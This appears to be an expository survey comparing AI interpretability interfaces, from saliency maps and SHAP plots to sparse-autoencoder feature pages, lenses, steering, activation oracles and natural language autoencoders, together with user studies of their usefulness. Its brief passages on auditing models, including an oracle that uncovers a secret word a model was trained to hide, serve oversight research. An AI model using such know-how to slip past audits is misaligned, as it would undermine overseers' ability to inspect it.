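# Comparing Interpretability Interfaces: What Each Is Good For and Where It Fails

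## What an interpretability interface is

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. It exists because nobody writes a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, line by line. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and training can produce billions of numbers that no one can read directly. Researchers have found many ways to make parts of a network understandable. Some methods draw a heatmap over a photograph, some list the words a model is close to producing, and some recent ones have a second AI model describe the first in a paragraph.

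An interpretability interface is what a user sees and can do when examining a model in one of these ways. The user might be a doctor deciding whether to accept a computer-generated diagnosis, an engineer looking for the cause of an error, or a researcher or AI agent checking a language model for unwanted behaviour before release. To judge whether some interfaces suit a given purpose better than others, one first has to know what each of them shows and where it comes from.

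### Activations, layers and features

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, does arithmetic on them and passes on new lists. The list at one layer, for one position in the input, is called an activation. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The activation of most interest is usually the residual stream, a running list for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. It holds little more than the token's identity at the first layer, but by the last layer it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

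In an image classifier, the positions form a grid over the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer as a cube. Two axes give the position, and the third gives the channel, which is one of the detectors that the network runs at every position. Each cell is one neuron, with a number for how strongly it fires.

Single neurons can be hard to interpret because some respond to a mixture of ideas, such as cats and cars, as Olah and colleagues found. Researchers therefore often look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. A direction is a particular pattern across the whole list of activation numbers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden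 Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. They work from the hypothesis that a model can store more features than its activations have numbers, because directions almost at right angles interfere only slightly with one another.

### Method, interface and task

A method computes something from a model. An interface presents the result and lets the user act on it. The task is what the user is trying to do. The three are easy to confuse. For example, "saliency map" can mean an algorithm or the heatmap on the screen, so "saliency maps help radiologists" could be about either.

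DARPA, the US military's research agency, already distinguished between method and interface in its explainable AI programme, which treated explainable models and explanation interfaces as complementary parts, according to *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). But designers often treat presentation as secondary and end up with systems that are no use to their intended users, according to *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, 2025).

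The computation and the interface can change independently. A lens, for example, turns an activation from a middle layer into a ranked list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, published a better calculation for one such lens. It is still a single matrix per layer, so researchers can use it with the existing display, and a user would see the same table with different words in it. The interface can also change while the computation stays the same. Neuronpedia, an open-source website for exploring the insides of models, has a page for each of millions of features, with coloured text and charts. A small change to the page's address returns the same data in JSON, a structured text format for programs. A person reading the page and an AI agent reading the JSON are using different interfaces to the same computation.

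An interface includes what the user can do as well as what the user sees. Labarta and colleagues collect possible actions from earlier work, including examining a case in more detail, comparing it with others, asking what would happen if the input were different, and switching between pictures and text. The explanation method has to support each of these actions, and some methods may be too slow. Labarta and colleagues cite research that users can wait only about one second before losing their train of thought, while the amount of computation that explanation methods need differs by orders of magnitude. A slow method can therefore rule out an interactive display, even if its explanations are good.

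### The design space of 2018

Olah and colleagues proposed describing any interface as a union of elements. Each element has a content, such as activations or attributions (scores for how much each part contributed to an output), and a style of presentation, such as a picture or a chart. The content belongs to a layer of the network. The designer divides that layer into atoms, which may be neurons, channels, grid positions or groups of these. Operations transform the content, for instance by filtering it or projecting it onto another layer.

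Their opening example is an interface for comparing two labels that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, might give to the same photograph. The interface breaks one of the network's hidden layers, mixed4d, into channels, which are the atoms. The computer identifies a channel only by an index number, so the interface shows each one as a synthetic picture of what excites it, such as a floppy ear or a dog's snout. This is the style of presentation. Hundreds of channels would still be too many for the user to examine, so the interface computes how much each one contributed to each of the two labels and keeps those that matter for them. Here attribution is the content and filtering is the operation. When the user hovers over one of the remaining pictures, a second element appears, a heatmap of where in the photograph that channel fired.

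The heatmap shows where in the photograph the floppy ear was, which the display loses when the designers sum a channel over the whole image. Grouping the layer by grid position instead would show where the evidence lay, but not which detectors supplied it. Individual neurons preserve both facts, but there are tens of thousands of them. Olah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reducing information to a human scale and preserving it, and they hold that every grouping loses some information.

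They suggest choosing the groups by calculation. Flatten the cube into a table $A$ with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then look for two much smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx SC$$

Each column of $S$ says where a group is active and the matching row of $C$ says which channels make it up. A handful of groups can then stand in for thousands of neurons. The groups fit one photograph only, and the next needs new ones. The designer must also choose which table to approximate. Factorising the activations favours what the network detected, factorising the attributions favours what caused the present output, and factorising the gradients favours what would change it. So even the choice of atoms depends on the user's task. (Olah and colleagues asked, separately, that interfaces not mislead the people who use them.)

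The scheme comes from image models but also applies to most displays for language models, where the atoms are usually tokens or features and snippets of text replace the pictures. It fits least well when a second model describes an activation in free prose, because prose has no fixed set of atoms.

### Attribution displays and feature visualisations

An attribution display gives a score to each pixel, word or other input, or to each internal part, and shows the scores as a heatmap or a bar chart. The simplest formula, which Olah and colleagues use throughout, multiplies a neuron's activation $a_i$ by the rate at which the output $y$ rises when that activation rises:

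$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

If a neuron's activation is 2 and the score for "labrador" rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the attribution is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This formula treats the network as linear, so it can be wrong where inputs interact. Users can do little with a traditional saliency map because it covers one label at a time and doesn't let them examine a point in more depth.

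SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, computes its scores differently. It treats the facts about a loan applicant as if they were revealed to the model one at a time, and measures how far each one moves the prediction. That amount depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders or approximates that average. The scores add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the model's average prediction. The user typically sees a bar for each fact, showing how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

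Feature visualisation instead shows what a neuron or channel responds to in general. An algorithm adjusts an image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation $a(x)$, in effect solving $x^{*} = \arg\max_x a(x)$. The alternative is to show real images that excite the neuron, but these can contain things that merely tend to occur alongside what it detects. Olah and colleagues pair each activation with an optimised image and sort by strength, which gives the user an illustrated list of what the network detected. They prefer pictures to verbal labels because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in how droopy and long the ear is and in what surrounds it.

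### Feature pages

For language models the usual source of features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, an encoder first decides how active each feature $i$ is, given the activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity:

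$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The penalty makes the description short. Their largest SAE has about 34 million features, but fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

The SAE returns only numbers, and the feature page is the interface people use to interpret them. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes a typical page, which shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the words it makes more and less likely, some statistics, and a label written by a language model, sometimes with a quality score. Users can enter text to see whether the feature activates, propose a better label or vote on existing ones, and save features to a list.

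A user may have to reconcile these parts. One feature on Neuronpedia, active on 0.041% of tokens (roughly one in 2,400), has the machine-written label "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", yet the words it promotes most are "typical", "example" and "sample". Someone who read only the label would probably form a different idea of the feature from someone who read only the promoted words.

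### Lenses

To produce its next word, a language model multiplies its final activation by an output matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The original logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the model had to speak at once. That assumes every layer uses the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drops the assumption by first translating the activation with a matrix $J_\ell$:

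$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

To get $J_\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change at layer $\ell$ shifts the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and average over a thousand prompts. (Norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens.)

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Neuronpedia uses the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model can answer "eight" without ever writing "spider", but a lens might show "spider" as an intermediate word. In Gurnee and colleagues' display, the user hovers over a table with a cell for each token and layer, and can pin a word to see its rank in every cell. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single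 token.

### Attribution graphs and steering controls

A lens or a feature page describes one point in a computation. An attribution graph connects the points. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace part of each layer with a more readable stand-in made of sparse features. For a single prompt they then draw a node for every active feature, every input token, each likely output and each error the stand-in makes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times the weight that links them:

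$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for that word's first letter to features for saying "DAG".

The conflict between human scale and completeness is acute here, because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The interface therefore lets a researcher hover over nodes, trace paths, select a subgraph and merge related features into "supernodes". The graphs also leave out why the model moved information from one token to another, and record only what it moved. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* has separate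 functions for computing a graph, viewing it and intervening on its features.

Intervening is the whole point of a steering control. Steering adds a vector $v$, often a feature's direction, to the model's activations while it runs:

$$h \to h + \alpha v$$

The user picks the vector and the strength $\alpha$ and gets back the text that the altered model writes. Neuronpedia also lets the user set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed, which makes a run repeatable. With steering, the user has to work out what the vector represents from a change in the model's behaviour, whereas most other interfaces show information about the model's internals for the user to interpret.

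### Interfaces that answer in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt with a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question, for example whether a text is positive in sentiment. At each placeholder, where the oracle's own activation is $h_i$, they add an activation $v_i$ from the model under study, scaled to the same length:

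$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the studied model was working under, whether a statement about a text is true, and which words came just before or after. Once it is trained, users can ask it any question. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to hint at a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The user takes an activation from the start of the model's reply and asks the oracle what the word is. Newer oracles, such as those in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), read several neighbouring layers at once.

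A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together to minimise the average rebuilding error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

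$V$ is the describing model, $z$ its description and $R$ the rebuilding model. The formula does not require $z$ to be readable or to mean what it appears to mean. To keep $z$ in plain language, the researchers first train both models on descriptions written by another language model, Claude Opus 4.5. They give Claude snippets of text and ask it to imagine which features of each snippet a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then penalise drift during the main training.

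An NLA gives the user a few short paragraphs for each activation, and an AI agent can search or summarise these in bulk. The user can also steer the model by editing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a model about to rhyme on "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions and used the difference as the steering vector. They also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because a question can suggest a plausible guess. However, a user can ask an oracle directly about a point of interest, which an NLA's description may not mention. Anthropic, the company behind this work, has used NLAs in auditing its own models.

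### The form of a comparative claim

Neuronpedia now offers lenses, NLAs, attribution graphs, steering and feature pages on one site, so a user can easily face a choice among them. "Feature pages are better than lenses" is no help with that choice, because it leaves out who is using them and for what. A claim that someone could test names a kind of user $u$, a task $t$ and a target model $m$. It then says that users with interface $A$ perform better than users with interface $B$, and also better than users with no interface:

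$$P(A \mid u,t,m) > P(B \mid u,t,m) \quad\text{and}\quad P(A \mid u,t,m) > P(\text{none} \mid u,t,m)$$

$P$ is average performance on the task, and an interface's uplift is the difference in $P$ between using it and using none. Both inequalities are necessary because $A$ can beat $B$ while both leave users worse off than no interface would. For someone auditing a language model, "none" normally means talking to the model and reading its replies, which may already be enough to do the job.

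The claim should also state how much compute and reading time the interface needs, because these differ enormously. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took Karvonen and colleagues 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. For a 27-billion-parameter model, one stage of NLA training took 16 such processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens that a person or a program then has to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at transcripts of about 10,000 tokens. An interface that performs best when time is unlimited may well do worse than a quick lens when the auditor has only an afternoon.

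## Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

Uplift measures whether an explanation is useful. Researchers often report something else, such as that an explanation matches the model's computation or that people find it convincing. Neither guarantees uplift, and an explanation can do well on one of these three measures and badly on the others.

### Three separate qualities

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to make this exact, by treating an explanation $e$ as a simplified stand-in for the model $f$. A researcher chooses a range of questions $q$ about the model, such as what it would output if a certain activation were zero. The researcher then compares the stand-in's answer, $S_e(q)$, with the true answer, $q(f)$, and averages the error:

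$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(f),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ sets how often each question comes up and $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. A lower $L$ means a more faithful explanation.

An explanation is faithful only with respect to certain questions. Suppose a model copies its input, a 0 or a 1, into two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part holds a 1. "The output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" both predict every ordinary output correctly. But if someone forces B to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, while the explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. Only an explanation that includes both parts predicts the output correctly whichever part is forced.

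Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to the person reading it. Researchers can measure it by asking people for ratings, without looking at the model. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a user's measured performance on a stated task.

An explanation can be faithful but useless. A complete printout of a network's weights fully specifies its computation, but nobody could use it to decide whether to trust a diagnosis. Shorter explanations can have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts, whereas an attribution graph typically has hundreds of nodes even after pruning.

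An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that outlines the bird in a photograph looks like a good explanation of the label "junco", even if the network relied on the branch. Language models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unfaithful too, because many believable stories fit the same answer.

Finally, an inexact explanation can still be useful. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argues that people can benefit from thinking of features as detectors even if the features aren't flawless detectors. If a channel responds to floppy ears but also to folded towels, calling it a "floppy-ear detector" would be slightly wrong, but it could still help an engineer work out why the network labelled a towel as a dog.

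### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, complained that evaluation in the field mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and what they do.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors test a diagnostic interface by using it to make diagnoses. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which analysts looked for fraud in online shopping. It reports that none of the three attribution methods tested (SHAP, LIME and Tree Interpreter) improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing the prediction alone.

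This is the only level that directly tests whether interface A works better than interface B for a given kind of user, task and model. It doesn't explain why A did better or show that A would do better elsewhere. It also takes experts away from their regular work, as it did the fraud analysts, and few organisations could spare enough experts to compare many interfaces.

Human-grounded evaluation tests real people, often members of the public, on a simplified task. Participants might predict the model's output from an explanation (a test of simulatability), or say what would have to change to get a different output. Such experiments can isolate one factor, such as which of two displays people understand better under severe time pressure. The results apply to experts doing the real task only if the simplified task keeps the features that matter, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed identifying those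 features as an open problem. In another of their examples, people choose the better of two explanations. By the definitions above, this measures plausibility, so it can't show that the preferred interface helps people do a task.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formula stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of features it uses. A current example is the automated interpretability score for SAE features, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then predicts which of $M$ new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions:

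$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction for text $m$ and $y_m$ is what the feature actually did. With such a score, researchers can rank two SAEs without recruiting participants. They can't use it to compare a feature page with a lens, because a lens has no learned features to describe. A higher score also doesn't mean that people will perform better, unless someone has shown that the two are correlated. For this reason, Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate after experiments with people had validated them, but they also accepted proxies for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

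To connect the levels, they imagined a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's measured performance on the task in each cell. Statistical analysis could then find hidden factors that make tasks alike, perhaps time pressure or the user's expertise. It could use these to predict which method would suit a new task, much as a shop predicts what a customer will buy. But each cell would require an experiment in a real application.

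### Sensible explanations of untrained networks

Researchers can rule out some methods without user studies. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether image heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They made heatmaps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another starting from the output, and made the heatmaps again. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change substantially. They also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Heatmaps from these networks should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

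The heatmaps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the researchers randomised the network, as they should. Plain gradients measure how much each pixel affects the output, and GradCAM works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network, showed no change however much of the network they randomised. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM, did not change either. The heatmaps from both guided methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network.

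The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores lost their relation to the originals almost as soon as randomisation began, but a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks had been randomised. The method multiplies the input by an averaged gradient, so the shape of the input shows through even when the gradient is random. Someone judging by eye could therefore easily mistake a heatmap of a randomised network for a real explanation.

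These conclusions about particular methods are not final, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images tested. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both highlighted the object that the network was trained to name and passed the modified test.

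*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the concern beyond heatmaps. It collects reports of several families of methods producing sensible-looking explanations of random networks, including SAEs and the search for circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour). The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

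In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings. A clear label and a high score on a feature page are therefore not enough to show that the model learned the feature.

The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

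$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

$T$ is the score for the real network and $T_b$ the score for copy $b$. If none of 100 copies matches the real network, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. When identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the copies. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word at the start and remains after passing through random layers. But the test casts doubt on the claim that the network learned to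 compute it.

### What a passed test leaves open

Many uses require a method to pass such a test. If a hospital shuffled the diagnoses in its training data and the heatmaps stayed the same, the heatmaps could not have explained how the model connects scans with diagnoses. The same reasoning applies to debugging a model or auditing it for something it learned in training. Some uses don't require this. For example, an overlay of edges might help a radiologist see a faint structure in a scan, even though it contains no information about the model.

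Passing the test is never enough by itself. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the result as a heatmap. It would pass, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different picture, but it would explain nothing. A more realistic failure is an explanation of the two-part model above that mentions only A. It depends on the network's real structure and predicts its outputs, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting for random networks "a low bar" and regards this kind of ambiguity as the deeper problem, since many incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour in large networks.

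A comparison between networks also doesn't show that people can interpret the display. Testing that requires an experiment with people, which needs its own controls. Users who do better with an explanation might have done just as well with a meaningless one, for example because any explanation made them slow down. One way to check is to give some users a scrambled version.

### Data scientists and displays they could not describe

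An interface can mislead even if everything it shows is accurate. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed in 2018 that a key mark of a trustworthy interface is that using it "should not cause users to implicitly draw incorrect assessments about the model". To apply this principle, evaluators have to find out what users believe after using the interface.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, did so with data scientists, using two common tools. One was SHAP. The other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a person:

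$$\text{score}(x) = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

The tool plots each curve $f_i$. These curves are the model, so the plots are faithful by construction, whereas SHAP produces a separate explanation of a more complex model.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, which produced a spike in the plots. Four of the 11 noticed this. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

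In a later survey of 197 data scientists, some participants saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the names so that the least important facts appeared to be the most important. This made no significant difference to how reasonable participants found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for use, but it did reduce their confidence that the model was reasonable. So participants reacted to the content of the displays, but they doubted the model when the fault was in the explanation.

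Only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants, depending on the plot, accurately described the axis that showed the scores. About half misunderstood it altogether, often taking the scores for the model's predictions. Some of the others gave partly correct answers, and describing an axis in one's own words is a demanding test. GAM users answered questions about the plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less taxing. But the two groups saw plots of different underlying models, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. The study also had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether either tool was useful in the sense of uplift.

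More experienced participants tended to be more reluctant to deploy the model. A follow-up, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), suggests that experience also has drawbacks. In the study, 12 experts and 11 novices used SHAP to explore data on Titanic passengers. The novices studied the plots closely and tended to treat them as the truth. The experts began with their own hypotheses, skimmed the plots and often wrote their own code instead. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model that the plots could have helped them find.

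Novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2% on ten questions about the model and its explanations, and the two groups were similarly confident. With so few people, the 6.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, so it is no evidence that novices are better. The "experts" were also all 30 or younger, and the researchers had classed people mainly by their scores on an AI literacy quiz. Experts were hard to recruit. Most of the first volunteers had high quiz scores but turned out to know much less than their scores suggested, and were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through universities and professional networks.

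The two studies suggest that novices may need a display that prompts them to question it, while experts may need one that shows how its numbers were calculated. A single average for "data scientists" would hide this difference.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Studies like these are uncommon. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to search a large database of research. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. After removing 16 that were off topic, they read the other 237 and found that 128 had tested their methods on people. That is 0.7% of the original total. (The laboratory's news article, *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested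 on humans*, gives the number as 126, which also rounds to 0.7%.)

The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues read only the papers that matched their search phrases and counted all the rest as untested. Their phrases left out "user study", a very common term. The search would have missed Kaur and colleagues' paper, whose abstract mentions a "contextual inquiry" and a "survey" but contains none of the required phrases. An earlier review, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their claims on people.

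The tests in the 128 papers were often weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many used students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for. Many also asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. A "yes" is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful or useful.

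## The same explanation shown in different ways

When researchers test explanations on people, participants always see a method's output through a display with certain controls. If they do badly, the cause could be what the method computed, how the designers showed it or what the controls allowed. Kaur and colleagues' comparison of SHAP with a GAM had this problem, because the two groups saw different plots of different models. To find out why one interface works better than another, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same.

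### Three causes of a difference

An interface's information is what the method computes, such as a SHAP score for each fact about a house. Its presentation is the form in which the user sees this, such as a bar chart or a sentence. Its actions are what the user can do, such as hiding the small scores or changing a fact to get a new prediction. For a given user, task and model, write $P(i,d,a)$ for average performance with information $i$, display $d$ and actions $a$. The effect of changing only the display is then

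$$P(i,d_1,a) - P(i,d_2,a)$$

This effect can depend on $i$ and $a$. A bar chart may work well for ten scores but be unreadable for ten thousand, unless the user can filter them.

The boundaries between the three are not perfectly sharp. Sorting bars by size adds no information but saves the user some work. When the user changes a fact and gets a new prediction, that action produces new information.

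### Changing only the presentation

The simplest test is to write one model in two ways. In *What do we even know about interpretability?* (2024), Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman compared how people used a model in disjunctive normal form, which lists alternative sets of conditions, and as a score function, which adds up points. Suppose a model flags a loan if at least two of three warning signs, A, B and C, are present. The first form is "flag if A and B, or A and C, or B and C". The second form, which flags the same loans, is "one point per sign, flag at two points".

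People relied more on the model and made more serious errors when they saw the score function. When the researchers gave the score function fractional points, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the list of conditions. In the loan example, this would be like giving each sign 1.37 points and flagging at 2.5, which changes no decision. So people's reliance may depend partly on how simple a model looks. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) likewise found that overreliance varied among models that researchers would consider equally interpretable.

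One possible reason is that people reason differently with different forms of explanation. Wang, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how people used rules, weights or a mix of both to work out a model's decision and what would change it. They identified seven strategies. A form that suits one strategy or task may well be awkward for another.

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three common plots of SHAP scores. The scores explained a model's price predictions for two houses in Boston, based on 12 facts such as the number of rooms and the local crime rate. The bar chart has a separate bar for each fact. The waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the model's average prediction to its prediction for this house, so users can see the scores add up. The force plot puts all the contributions on one line, with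 those that raise the price opposite those that lower it.

The researchers analysed answers from 267 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person used two of the three plots, one per house, and answered nine questions with each. Two of the nine were about which facts mattered most, four about whether a fact raised or lowered the price, and three about the combined effect of several facts.

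The force plot did worst. By the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant had about an 87% chance of answering one of the two basic questions correctly with the bar chart, and 77% with the force plot. The waterfall plot is meant to show how scores add up, but on the first house it was no better than the bar chart, even for questions about combined effects. It did slightly better on the second house. The force plot's disadvantage disappeared on the second house, when participants had already used another plot. People who reported more skill with charts did not benefit more from the more complicated plots.

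Even this comparison changed more than one thing. The waterfall and force plots included the average and final predictions, whereas the bar chart showed only the scores. The force plot was also horizontal while the other two were vertical, so Collaris and colleagues could not tell whether people struggled with the layout or with the idea of opposing forces. They then tried to improve the plots by making the waterfall read from top to bottom and moving the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where people usually expect them. Another 279 people did no better overall with the new versions.

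Participants commonly made the same error with all the plots. When the researchers asked what would happen to the predicted price if a fact such as the crime rate increased, 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. SHAP scores measure how much the present crime rate contributed to the prediction, but a further increase could have a different effect, so the scores don't show whether the price would rise or fall. Participants may have relied on common sense about house prices instead.

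### Changing only the information

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, did the reverse, keeping the screen the same and changing the calculation behind it. "SHAP" can refer to several calculations. All of them reveal the facts about a case to the model bit by bit, but the model still needs some value for each fact that remains hidden. If $S$ is the set of revealed facts and $H$ the set of hidden ones, the model's expected output is

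$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_H)\big]$$

The researcher has to choose where the hidden values $X_H$ come from. They could be zeros, averages, random values from other cases, values from similar cases, or values from altered versions of the case that would get a different result.

The choice of baseline can change a bar's sign. Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for each late payment, and an applicant has made 3. The bar shows +6 points if the baseline is no late payments, but −2 if it is an average of 4. Both bars are correct, but the first makes the payment history look worrying and the second makes it look reassuring.

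The researchers tested eight versions on 37 people, 5 of them professional fraud analysts. Participants decided whether cases were risky in 3,735 reviews covering card payments, loans, incomes and maternal health. They saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest contributions, and short sentences generated from those contributions. In some reviews they saw no explanation.

None of the eight versions significantly changed how often participants were right. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. But the versions did affect participants' opinions. The odds of rating an explanation as clear were 1.52 times the average when the calculation drew each hidden value independently from the data, and 0.57 times the average when it used zeros. With three of the versions, the odds of greater confidence were 1.49 to 1.58 times the odds with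 no explanation. People who feel surer without being more accurate may be less willing to check a wrong decision.

The accuracy results are imprecise, however. For the best version, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is possible. The comparison of calculations is also weakened because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate every version so that it would run fast enough. The network's choice of the most important fact matched that of a slower, more exact calculation only 53% of the time for the version that uses altered cases, and 63% for the version that uses similar cases. These two versions raised confidence most, so participants may have been gaining confidence from explanations that were often wrong about the calculation they were meant to show.

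The study also tested whether standard formulas for measuring explanation quality can predict people's reactions, and found no positive association with clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident with explanations that concentrated on a few facts, although researchers often assume that people find such explanations easier.

### Changing several things at once

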